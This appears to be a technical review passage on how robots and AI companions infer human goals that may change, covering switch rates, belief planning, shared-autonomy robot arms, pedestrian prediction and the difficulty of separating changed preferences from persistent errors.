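As with the two-option user, the assumed switch rate determines how quickly the dog follows a change of target. Suppose each of the shepherd's moves points towards the ghost he wants with probability 0.8 and towards each of the other two with probability 0.1. He has been chasing ghost 1 for a long time and now moves towards ghost 2. The table shows the probabilities the dog assigns to ghost 1 and ghost 2 being the target, in that order, as he makes more moves towards ghost 2.

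| Assumed switch rate | After one move towards ghost 2 | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% / 4% | 70% / 29% | 23% / 76% |
| 0.1 | 63% / 32% | 18% / 79% | 3% / 95% |
| 0.2 | 43% / 50% | 10% / 87% | 3% / 95% |

If the dog herds whichever ghost is more likely to be the shepherd's target, it wastes two turns after a real change when it assumes that switching is rare. When it assumes a switching rate of 0.2, as in CAPIR's example, it leaves ghost 1 after a single move by the shepherd that points to another ghost. If that move was a slip and the shepherd's next move points to ghost 1 again, the dog returns after one turn in the wrong direction.

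If the shepherd makes 50 moves without changing targets, about ten of them will point to some other ghost, and the hasty dog loses at least one turn each time. It gains two turns on the slow dog at every real change, so the shepherd would have to change targets roughly five times in 50 moves before the hasty dog did better than the slow one. The dog that assumes a rate of 0.1 ignores an isolated slip and loses only one turn to a real change, so it does well whether or not the shepherd changes targets.

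Counting turns this way assumes that the dog can easily undo a wrong move. If the move takes it through a one-way door, reacting too early can be much worse than reacting late.

### POMCoP: searching over beliefs

A companion that foresees such a trap could wait for more evidence or ask the player which target they are after. Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *POMCoP*, present a system that chooses between these options by planning over its own future beliefs. Macindoe (2013), in *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems*, sets out the approach in detail. It rests on an algorithm called Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning, which estimates how good each action is by simulating many possible continuations of the game:

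1. Draw a possible hidden state from the current belief, such as "the player is chasing the red robber".
2. Choose an action for the companion. The search favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
3. Simulate the player's reply using the human model, which may also switch the player to a new target. Record what the companion would see or hear.
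4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, following a tree that branches at every action and every observation. On reaching a branch that is not yet in the tree, add it and play out the rest of the game with quick, largely random moves.
5. Add the resulting reward to the running average of every action along the path.

In most of Macindoe's tests, the companion ran 50,000 of these simulations and took the action with the highest average. After seeing what the player actually did, it kept the simulated states that matched, and those became its new belief.

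Inside the tree, the companion's choice can depend only on what it would have observed by then, not on the target drawn in step 1. This restriction gives questions their value. The companion follows a different plan if the player answers "red" than if the player answers "blue", and the average for asking includes the benefit of both plans.

A companion might stand between two one-way doors, with a robber behind each and the player equally likely to be chasing either one. Going through the correct door leads to a capture in 10 turns and the wrong one in 40, so choosing immediately takes 25 turns on average. Asking the player and hearing a truthful answer adds two turns to the 10, for a total of 12. If the player's own moves will not reveal the target for another six turns, waiting takes 16 turns in total, so the companion should ask. If the next move will reveal it, waiting takes 11, so the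 companion should stay quiet. CAPIR's averaging rule gives 11 for waiting in both cases because it assumes that all doubt will be gone by the next turn. In the first case, a companion using this rule would wait, get the same result a turn later and wait again.

### Where planning over beliefs helped

Macindoe tested the method in Cops and Robbers, a game in which the player and the companion have to corner a robber together. The simulated player picked a robber at random and took the shortest path towards it, except for a random move one time in ten. When asked about the target, the player told the truth nine times in ten and otherwise gave a random answer. The baseline companion used CAPIR's averaging rule and could not ask questions. Each companion played 100 games on each of five maps.

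The best companion overall used belief planning, could ask questions, and had a nearly exact model of how the simulated player moved. On four of the maps, it consistently asked for the target within its first four actions. Without questions, it usually did only slightly worse, though on one map it tended to choose a door before it knew where the player was going.

A third version of the belief planner gives the fairest comparison with the averaging companion, because it could not ask questions and used the same kind of human model. On most maps the two behaved alike. On one map the belief planner did very badly because it misread the player's first moves, went through a one-way door after the wrong robber and got stuck. Its model predicted that the player would cooperate by driving the right robber towards it, but the simulated player took the shortest path.

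The switching model made this error worse. Macindoe's belief planner assumed that the player picks a new target with probability 0.1 at each step, so it treated going through the wrong door as a mistake that a later change of target might correct. The averaging companion planned as if the target would never change, so it rated the door as a greater risk. Its assumption was correct in this game because the simulated players never switched targets.

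In Macindoe's version of the ghost game, the simulated shepherd could switch targets, choosing again among the remaining ghosts with probability 0.1 at each step. On both maps, the belief planner needed about as many steps as the averaging companion. The dog had no way to ask which ghost the shepherd was after, and if it herded the wrong one, it lost little by turning round. The belief planner took about 6 seconds per move on one map and 13 on the other, while the averaging companion took less than 20 milliseconds.

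These results favour belief planning when mistakes are hard to undo and the companion can ask the player questions. They don't show that it works better with players who change their minds, because the game with real switching had neither feature. Macindoe's players were also all simulated, so the results don't show whether people would find the questions annoying.

Macindoe also tried a companion that looked only one step ahead at how its beliefs might change. On some maps it reached a door and kept asking the player about the target endlessly, because it remained too unsure to go through. With one step of lookahead, it could not predict that the answer would leave it in the same position.

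### Cooks who change recipe

When a shepherd switches to another ghost, little from the old chase matters except where everyone is standing. But a cook who switches from a salad to a stew can still use the chopped vegetables. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a kitchen robot that has to work out which of the cook's earlier actions are still relevant.

The robot keeps several subsets of the cook's past actions and checks whether each could belong to a known recipe. If no subset fits a known recipe once a new action is added, the robot infers that the cook has changed recipes. It then looks for a combination of old actions that fits with the new one, dropping the most recipe-specific actions first because a common step, such as chopping fruit, is more likely to remain useful.

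The robot plans a few steps ahead, without ever asking what the cook is making, and prefers actions that would help with many of the recipes still possible. In this kitchen nobody can repeat an action, so if the robot does the common steps, the cook is left with the distinctive ones, which reveal the recipe. The robot influences what the cook does next to learn the goal, without trying to change it.

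Ghose and colleagues simulated cooks working with 30 recipes, which gives 870 ordered pairs of a first and a second choice. Some cooks kept to one recipe, others could switch once at a random point, and a third group could switch and also made mistakes at 10 per cent of steps. The researchers mainly compared their method with a recursive Bayesian filter, which predicts and corrects much as CAPIR does. When cooks never switched, the robot made its last wrong guess at about the same stage with either method, roughly halfway through. When cooks switched, the robot using the new method settled on the right recipe sooner, and the robot and cook wasted fewer steps, even when the cook made mistakes.

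However, the filter only observed, while the new robot also acted to learn the recipe, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of sorting through old actions from the benefit of acting to learn. Ghose and colleagues also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon recognised that the cook had switched to a fruit parfait, but the filter performed poorly until the last step.

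This robot detects a change of recipe when the cook does something that the old recipe rules out, so unlike CAPIR it needs no switch rate. It can still react late if the old and new recipes share many steps, or too early if the cook picks up the wrong ingredient by mistake.

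## Robot arms that share control with a user

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same body. For example, someone with a motor impairment may use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup. A typical joystick has only three axes, but the arm's hand can move and turn in six independent ways, so the user has to keep switching modes, such as between moving the hand and turning it. The robot tries to infer which object the user wants and adds its own motion to the user's.

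Many systems predict the user's most likely goal and blend the user's command with a motion towards it, adding more of that motion as the prediction becomes more certain. On a cluttered table, this can leave the user without help for a long time because no single object is clearly the most likely goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, call this approach predict-then-blend and propose a POMDP in which the robot helps with all the likely goals at once.

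### Inferring the goal from the joystick

The state in this POMDP consists of the arm's position x, which the robot can see, and the user's goal g, which it cannot see and which never changes. The observations are the user's inputs. The robot models the user as Boltzmann-rational, with each unit of wasted cost making an input about 2.7 times less likely, and assumes that the user does not take its help into account. For example, suppose there is a cup on the left and a canteen on the right, and a push in the wrong direction wastes one unit. A single push to the left then raises the robot's belief that the user wants the cup from 0.5 to 0.73.

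Javdani and colleagues deliberately ignore the path the arm has taken when inferring the user's goal. Many earlier methods inferred the goal from the arm's starting and current positions, which works if the user alone is moving it. But a robot that predicts the user wants the cup will itself move the arm towards the cup. If it then treated the new position as further evidence for the cup, its own actions would make it more and more confident. In Javdani and colleagues' system, the arm may keep moving after the user lets go of the joystick, but the robot's belief about the goal stays the same.

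### Helping with several goals at once

Finding the best action in this POMDP takes too much computation, so the robot uses the same averaging rule as the kitchen assistant and CAPIR. For each action a, it takes Q_g(x, a, u), the expected cost of that action if the goal is g and the user gives input u, and averages that cost over its belief b. This approximation is called QMDP, and Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed it in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It is also called hindsight optimization, because the robot evaluates each action as if it will know the goal from the next step on.

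If the arm is halfway between the cup and the canteen, no movement helps with both, so the robot waits to help until the user's inputs suggest which one they want. If both objects are ahead of the arm, moving forward helps with either, so the robot moves forward even when it considers both equally likely to be the user's goal.

To calculate each Q_g, Javdani and colleagues assume that the user will stop steering and the robot will finish the task alone. This is unrealistic, but it makes the costs easy to compute and prevents errors in the human model from distorting them. The cost also includes the squared difference between the robot's motion and the motion the user commanded, which discourages the robot from overriding the user.

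### Why a robot using QMDP never pays for an answer

Suppose the robot could ask the user which object they want. Asking costs c and leaves the arm where it is. Let V_g be the lowest cost of reaching goal g from that position when the robot knows the goal. QMDP puts the total cost of asking at

c + the sum over all g of b(g) × V_g.

If the robot instead waits for one step, at a cost of w, QMDP puts the total at

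w + the sum over all g of b(g) × V_g.

The sums are identical because QMDP assumes that the robot will know the goal after any action, even one that reveals nothing. So if waiting carries a smaller penalty than asking, the robot will never ask, however uncertain it is about the goal.

QMDP can make a large mistake because it assigns no value to the user's answer. When the game companion stood between two one-way doors, asking about the target took 12 turns in total, while guessing took 25 on average.

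Javdani and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that the user keeps steering, so the robot gets new evidence without asking. They also expect that repeated questions would frustrate people. The first argument is weaker when the assistance works well, because some users who liked the system gave only enough input to correct the arm, which leaves the robot with less evidence if they change their minds. Search over beliefs, as in POMCoP, can account for the value of asking questions, and *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes assistance designed to draw clearer commands from the user.

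### Planning for a user who may switch

If the goal can change, the robot needs a prediction step in its belief update, and it also needs different values for its actions. QMDP normally assumes that a user who wants the cup now will want it until the end. To allow for later switches, the robot has to calculate

Q_g(x, a) = C_g(x, a) + the sum over all g′ of D(g′ | g) × V_g′(x′),

where C_g is the immediate cost, x′ is the arm's next position, and D(g′ | g) is the probability that a user who wants g now will want g′ at the next step. V_g′ is the lowest value of Q_g′ at the new position, so it allows for further switches too. The robot then averages Q_g over its belief as before.

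Better tracking of the current goal cannot replace this correction. Suppose the robot is certain that the user currently wants the cup. It can get to the cup in four seconds by reaching behind a divider, but if the user switches to the canteen on the way, it has to back out and takes twelve seconds in total. A route above the divider takes five seconds without a switch and seven with one.

A robot that treats the goal as permanent goes behind the divider. If the chance that the user switches goals is one in five, that route takes 5.6 seconds on average and the open route takes 5.4. The open route is faster on average whenever the chance of a switch exceeds one in six.

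An incorrect switch rate distorts the robot's plans as well as its beliefs. When the robot is unsure of the goal, the correction can also make it less cautious, because moving towards the wrong object seems less harmful if the user might later want that object. Macindoe's belief planner underestimated the risk of one-way doors for this reason, in a game where the simulated players never switched goals.

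The correction also makes planning harder. Javdani and colleagues can solve for each goal separately, but when the user can switch goals, the value of each goal depends on the values of all the others. Under the corrected rule, the robot still has no reason to ask questions, because it plans as if it will immediately see every change of goal.

### Faster help that people did not prefer

Javdani and colleagues tested their method against predict-then-blend with ten people who had experience in robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each system. Both systems inferred the goal the same way. With the new method, participants finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021).

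Some of this advantage may come from the new method starting to help earlier. It assisted from the starting position, while the blending system began only once the hand was near enough to an object. The recorded trials did not include direct control, so they don't show how much either system improved on an unassisted joystick.

Participants recognised that the new method was faster, but they tended to prefer blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the new method 4.1. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the new method. Neither result was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people. Participants also felt more in control with blending, and one complained that the new method seemed to have a mind of its own.

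People who preferred blending often pushed against the new method's movements. This also causes problems for the goal inference, because its human model assumes that users ignore the robot's help. If someone pushes left only to stop the arm from drifting right, the robot takes this as evidence that they want something on the left.

The cost function includes a penalty for overriding the user, but the penalty is the same for everyone. How much control a person wants to keep is a hidden preference, and it may change with use. One participant disliked the new method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. This is only one person's comment, but it describes a preference that changed because of the robot's behavior, and the model cannot represent that kind of change.

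### Letting the goal change during a reach

In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2018) include goal changes in the belief update. At each update, the user keeps the same goal with probability 1 − Δ and switches to each of the other n − 1 goals with probability Δ/(n − 1). They set Δ to 0.1. The correction step uses the distance from the hand to each object and, in the full version of their method, the direction of the joystick. A Boltzmann-rational human model allows for imprecise steering.

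The robot measures its confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. It gives no help if the gap is 30 percentage points or less, because helping with the wrong goal can be worse than not helping. If the gap is above 90 points, it contributes 70 per cent of the combined command. With two objects, the gap after the prediction step is never more than 80 points, so the robot contributes 70 per cent only if the latest observation supports its guess.

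A switch rate of 0.1 per update makes more sense as a way to forget old evidence than as a literal estimate of how often users change goals. At ten updates a second, for example, it would mean that users change their minds once a second on average. Jain and Argall average their observations over two seconds, so successive observations largely repeat the same information, but the filter treats each one as new evidence. Forgetting old evidence quickly limits the overconfidence this causes.

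Their robot tracks changes of goal but does not plan for them. It moves towards the most likely object and treats all the others as obstacles, which can lengthen the path if the user switches. It also uses distance as evidence of the user's goal, so moving the hand closer to the object it already rates most likely can reinforce that estimate, a feedback that Javdani and colleagues avoid.

### What happened when users switched

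Twelve people with no experience of robot arms tested the method with a three-axis joystick. They had no motor impairments. In four tasks, which included fetching objects, pouring and placing something in a dish rack, they steered to every goal and then did one extra trial in which they deliberately changed goals on the way. They pressed a button to mark the moment of the change. Jain and Argall compared four ways to infer the goal:

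| Method | Evidence | Switch probability |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic | Current distance to each object | None |
| Memory-based | Starting and current position of the hand | None |
| Distance filter | Distance at each update | 0.1 |
| Full filter | Distance and joystick direction at each update | 0.1 |

The memory-based method scores each goal by how much longer the user's route to it is than the direct route from the start. If the method measures routes by distance alone, the part already travelled is the same for every goal and cancels out. The scores then depend only on how much closer the hand has come to each object since the start.

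Suppose two objects are each 50 centimetres from the start and 60 centimetres apart. A user who moves 30 centimetres towards the first and then turns towards the second has to travel another 19 centimetres before the method favours it.

While participants steered without assistance, the memory-based method was correct more of the time than the full filter if they kept the same goal, and less of the time if they switched, but neither difference was significant. After a switch, the memory-based method often gave a high probability to the wrong goal, and the full filter scored significantly better on log-loss, a measure that penalises confident errors heavily. The amnesic method was correct least often because it usually identified the goal only near the end.

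These results don't show how much the switch probability contributed. The full filter also uses the joystick input, which can reveal a change of direction well before the hand is closer to the new object. To separate the two effects, Jain and Argall would have had to run the same filter with Δ set to zero. They leave the choice of switch rate to future work. The participants also planned their changes in advance and knew when they made them, so their steering may have been clearer than that of someone who hesitates between two objects.

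People also find it difficult to infer the goal of a moving arm. In a separate test, the same participants watched 30 recorded movements, eight of which changed goal partway, and named the object they thought the arm was heading for. They were correct less of the time when the goal changed, though they revised their guesses quickly. The full filter was correct more of the time than the participants, who often said they were unsure.

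Participants then repeated the steering tasks with assistance. With either filter, they finished significantly faster and switched control modes less often than with direct control. They were also faster with the full filter than with the distance filter. But everyone used direct control first, the distance filter second and the full filter last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Jain and Argall measured performance but did not ask participants which system they preferred, so their study cannot show whether these participants shared the preference for control that Javdani and colleagues observed.

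### Newer shared-control systems

Some recent systems omit the switch probability. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines the user's steering with their gaze. It multiplies the previous belief by the probability of the new observations, without a prediction step. A user who steers towards one object for three seconds and then changes their mind must therefore give as much evidence for the new object as they gave for the first before the robot considers the two equally likely. Gaze can speed this up if people look at the new object before they steer towards it.

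A user can also correct an outdated guess sooner if they can see which goal the robot is pursuing. The robot in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) chooses motions that both move towards the inferred goal and make that goal obvious. This is mainly meant to let people stop steering once the robot has correctly inferred their goal, but someone who has switched from the cup to the canteen would also see that the arm was still heading for the cup. However, the motion that shows the goal most clearly may not be the quickest way to reach it.

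All of the belief updates above are also limited to the goals on the robot's list. If the user switches to an unlisted object, the robot will interpret their steering as evidence for a listed one. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an 18-person study of this problem. The study compares direct control, assistance based on a supplied list of goals that is sometimes incomplete or wrong, and a system that finds possible goals with a camera.

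*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of guesses and updates them as evidence arrives, together with a language model that helps infer the goal. In a study with 12 participants, the system identified their goals more accurately than a competing system called CASPER and had a higher ratio of assistance time to inference time. Participants had to steer the robot through the whole task the first time they used it because it had not yet learned any skills.

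## A pedestrian leaves the predicted path: changed goal or human error

A robot that shares a room with a walking person has to predict where the person will be in the next few seconds. If the person turns off the expected route, they may have chosen a new destination, be avoiding something the robot hasn't detected, or have taken a wrong turn. A robot that, like the robot arms, only keeps a list of possible goals has to treat the turn as evidence for one of them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) adds a second hidden variable for how well the robot's model currently explains the person's movements.

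### Confidence in the human model

Their robot is a small quadcopter that has to cross a room without coming too close to someone on foot. It assumes that the person wants to reach a goal θ by the shortest route. A step u from position x then has the value

Q(x, u; θ) = −(length of the step) − (distance left to θ after the step).

A step straight towards the goal wastes nothing, and a one-metre step directly away from it wastes two metres. The Boltzmann formula, also known as the noisy-rational formula, turns these values into probabilities:

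P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β · Q(x, u; θ)) / the sum over all possible steps u′ of exp(β · Q(x, u′; θ)).

Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient because it measures how reliably the person takes the best step, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model. If someone walks around a puddle that the robot cannot detect, their sensible path looks irrational to the robot.

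After each step, the robot applies the usual correction to a joint belief about β and θ:

b′(β, θ) is proportional to P(u | x; β, θ) × b(β, θ).

Between observations, the robot also moves its belief about β slightly towards a uniform distribution, so that older steps count for less. Fisac and colleagues note that the goal can change over time in the same way. To plan a flight, the robot predicts the person's position under every combination of β and θ, weights the predictions by its belief, and rejects any path if it estimates the chance of a collision at more than 1 per cent. The prediction stays narrow along the route to the goal when confidence is high, and spreads out in all directions when it is low.

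### How a turn can lower confidence instead of changing the goal

Suppose a person takes one-metre steps north, east, south or west. The robot's model includes two possible goals, a door far to the north and a desk far to the east, and two values of β. At β = 3, the person steps towards the goal 91 per cent of the time, to each side 4.5 per cent of the time and away from it 0.2 per cent of the time. At β = 0, the person steps in each direction 25 per cent of the time, whatever the goal. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to β = 0 and 0.25 to each goal with β = 3.

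The person takes three steps north and then three steps either east, towards the desk, or west, towards a window that isn't on the robot's list. The table shows the robot's final belief, first if it assumes the goal never changes and then if it assumes a switch rate of 0.1 per step. For simplicity, β stays constant.

| Last three steps | Assumed switch rate | Door | Desk | Low confidence (β = 0) |
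|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the desk | 0 | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Towards the desk | 0.1 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Towards the window | 0 | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| Towards the window | 0.1 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

The person walked efficiently to one listed goal and then towards another, but a robot that assumes a fixed goal concludes that its model is poor, because neither the door nor the desk explains the whole walk. This robot needs to see five steps towards the desk before it considers the desk the most likely explanation. With the switch rate of 0.1, one step is enough. The switch rate makes little difference when the person walks towards the window, because the robot has no goal in that direction.

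Lowering confidence in its predictions is often a reasonable response for a robot that only has to avoid collisions. The robot should leave more room whether the person has made a mistake, noticed a spill or thought of somewhere else to go. An assistant, however, needs to know why the person left the predicted path. If the person is carrying a heavy box, the assistant should open a different door if their goal has changed, but point out the right door if they have taken a wrong turn.

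### The quadcopter tests

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared their method with two robots whose confidence, β, was fixed at 10 and 0.05 respectively. A β of 10 makes a step about 22,000 times less likely for each metre it wastes, while a β of 0.05 makes it only 5 per cent less likely.

When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three methods did about equally well. In the next test, people had to walk around a coffee spill that wasn't on the robot's map. The robot that updated its confidence stayed farther from the person and reached its own goal sooner than the other two. In the last test, people walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which wasn't one of the goals the robot knew. All three methods kept similar distances, but the robot that updated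 its confidence was several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people at the spill than the robot that updated its confidence. Fisac and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that the noisy-rational formula treats the errors at each step as independent. Four one-metre steps in random directions typically take someone about two metres from where they started, but a person walking steadily around an obstacle can cover nearly four. Low confidence therefore spreads the prediction out without accounting for a person who keeps going the same way for a reason the robot doesn't know.

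They also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration. In the simulated flights, the recorded people could not react to the robot, which matches an assumption of the method. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested a wheeled robot among up to five people walking between goals in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. People often adjusted their movements to the robot's. There were some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people.

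Their robot also tracks β and the goal together. When someone leaves a goal, the robot resets its belief so that every combination of the two is equally likely. This suits a shopper who has picked up one item and sets off for the next, but not one who changes their mind halfway down an aisle. The robot makes a prediction by simulating 8,192 possible walks, each with a goal and a β drawn from its current belief. Each simulated walker keeps the same goal to the end, so the prediction does not allow for later changes of mind.

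### When a record of signals separates drift from noise

A long record of signals can reveal the two-option user's rates of switching and error, much as it revealed the drift and noise of a random walk. Write s = +1 when the user wants A and s = −1 when the user wants B, and code the signals in the same way. Each signal y is then

y = s × n,

where n is +1 if the signal is correct, with probability q, and −1 if it is wrong. The average of n is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

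Now compare two signals that are k steps apart, by averaging their product over a long record. Three factors contribute to it:

- The errors in the two signals are independent, so each contributes a factor of 2q − 1.
- At each step between the signals, the preference keeps its sign with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε, which contributes a factor of 1 − 2ε per step.

The correlation between signals k steps apart is therefore

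(2q − 1)² × (1 − 2ε)^k.

With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288 for neighbouring signals and 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.230 for signals two steps apart. An observer who knows only these two numbers can divide the second by the first to get 0.8, which gives ε = 0.1. Dividing 0.288 by 0.8 then gives (2q − 1)² = 0.36, so q is either 0.8 or 0.2. If the observer also assumes the signals are better than chance, q must be 0.8.

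Noise reduces the correlation between signals by the same factor at every distance, whereas drift reduces it more as the distance grows. The correlation of neighbouring signals alone would not be enough to tell them apart. A user with a constant preference and signals that are correct 76.8 per cent of the time would also give a correlation of 0.288 between neighbouring signals, but the correlation between signals two steps apart would still be 0.288 instead of 0.230.

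The method fails if q = 0.5, because the signals then carry no information. It also fails if ε = 0.5, because a preference drawn afresh at every step is indistinguishable from noise. Even with the favourable numbers above, the observer needs about 1,300 signals before the gap between the two correlations is twice its standard error. A method that uses the whole sequence would need fewer, but both rates would still have to stay constant throughout the record.

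### A persistent error that looks like a changed preference

As with the random walk, the calculation works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the user has wanted A all along but sometimes confuses the buttons and presses the one for B when they mean A. This confusion starts or ends with probability 0.1 at each step and is equally likely to be present or absent at the beginning. The user also makes independent slips one time in five, as before.

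The variable e is +1 when the user has the buttons right and −1 when they confuse them. Each signal is now y = e × n. Since e follows the same rule as s, every sequence of signals has the same probability as with the changing preference. The correlations are again 0.288 and 0.230, and no statistical method can distinguish the two users by their signals, however long the record is.

The two explanations call for opposite actions. After a long run of B signals, an agent that assumes a changing preference is 96.4% confident that the user now wants B, so it serves B. An agent that assumes a persistent error is just as confident that the user has confused the buttons, so it serves A. If the right option earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −9, each agent expects to average 0.64 per step, but it will average −8.64 if the other explanation is true.

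A pedestrian who is mistaken about where the door is can walk just as steadily in the wrong direction. Tracking β does not solve this problem, because β represents independent errors.

Economists and psychologists study a similar ambiguity in choices over time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, once the 30 days have passed, take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. An assistant could treat this as a new preference and hand over the $100, or treat it as a persistent bias towards immediate rewards and wait for the $110.

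To tell the two explanations apart, the agent needs to make a change that would have a different effect under each, such as labeling the buttons more clearly. If the runs of B signals then stop, confusion was the likely cause. But this test assumes that new labels change only how well the user expresses a preference and not the preference itself, and the agent cannot verify that assumption from the original signals.

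### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They assume the observer already knows this policy perfectly and can predict what the person will do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

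Knowing a person's policy π does not rule out any reward function, because for every reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. If the person seems to want coffee, an observer could just as well say that they want tea and that their planner makes them fetch coffee regardless of what they want.

One might hope to reject such explanations because they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

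| What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed set of habits |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Always takes the best immediate option |
| To avoid doing what they are doing | Always takes the worst immediate option |

Any correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into any of the three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest correct explanation.

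The same reasoning shows that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A person who wants R and is good at getting it would behave identically to a person who wants −R and is equally good at getting the opposite of what they want. Describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs. An assistant that chose the wrong description would consistently work against the person.

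Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than these absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The formal results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character.

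A designer could exclude the three absurd explanations by hand. The two-option user is a harder case because both explanations are ordinary. People change their minds, and they also repeat the same mistake for a while. Allowing the preference to change also adds possible explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reward can then be ambiguous at every time step, and proposes an algorithm that searches for a sequence of rewards with as few switches as possible. This helps to determine when the reward changed, but the algorithm still assumes a model of how rewards lead to behaviour.

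### Extra assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which cannot come from observing behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and their judgements often agree.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few modest assumptions would be enough. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the opposite reward function, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

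If we assume that people are close to optimal, a changing preference better explains the two-option user's behaviour. The user's signals are correct 80 per cent of the time if the preference changes, but only 50 per cent of the time if it is constant and the user confuses the buttons half the time. The assumption gives a definite answer, but does so by treating every lasting mistake as a change of mind.

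Tasks with known rewards are more informative. If the agent watched the user order from a written list for somebody else, it would know which button was correct, so a run of wrong orders would reveal the confusion. The agent would still have to assume that the user makes the same kind of mistake when ordering for themselves. Shah and colleagues warn that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

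Shah and colleagues ran experiments with simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards and had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They trained a neural network to learn how these people planned, then used it to infer what the people wanted. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it, even when the researchers supplied some of the true rewards. They conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, agents will need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

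A bias can even help the observer infer what a person wants, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a hole whatever they wanted, so the observer learns nothing about their preferences. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but the first would be much more plausible if an observer could see that her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and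 calls when the odds are good. The observer would have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder to learn for a human brain than for a labelled computer program.

### Changing rewards in mice

Researchers who study animals face the same problem and still fit changing rewards to behaviour. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analyses recordings of mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 locations. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point of the maze. The other ten had not been deprived of water, and their maze had no usable water port.

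The method represents the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few maps:

reward at location s and time t = the sum over all maps k of (weight of map k at time t) × (value of s on map k).

One map might give a high value to the water port and another to the mouse's home. The maps stay the same while the weights change. Ashwood and colleagues estimated the maps and weights from the mice's paths, and used held-out paths to choose the number of maps.

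Two maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. Water had the higher reward when a mouse entered the maze, but home had the higher reward after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and a map with rewards in many places throughout the maze but not at home, which Ashwood and colleagues interpret as a wish to explore. In both groups, the method predicted the held-back paths much better than two methods that assume a constant reward.

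Several assumptions made this possible:

- **Few maps.** A separate reward for every location and second would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers for a visit of 20 seconds. With two maps, the method needs only 2 × (127 + 20) = 294.
- **Slow change.** The weights follow a random walk with small steps, so neighbouring moments provide evidence about each other.
- **Rewards depend on location only.** A mouse gets no reward for a particular movement or for what it did earlier.
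- **Noisy-rational mice.** The mice choose their moves by the Boltzmann formula, with no persistent errors.
- **Similar visits.** Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar paths for each group, and assumed that the weights followed the same course in all of them. The selection also left out roughly the first 25 visits by each animal, when it was still learning the maze.

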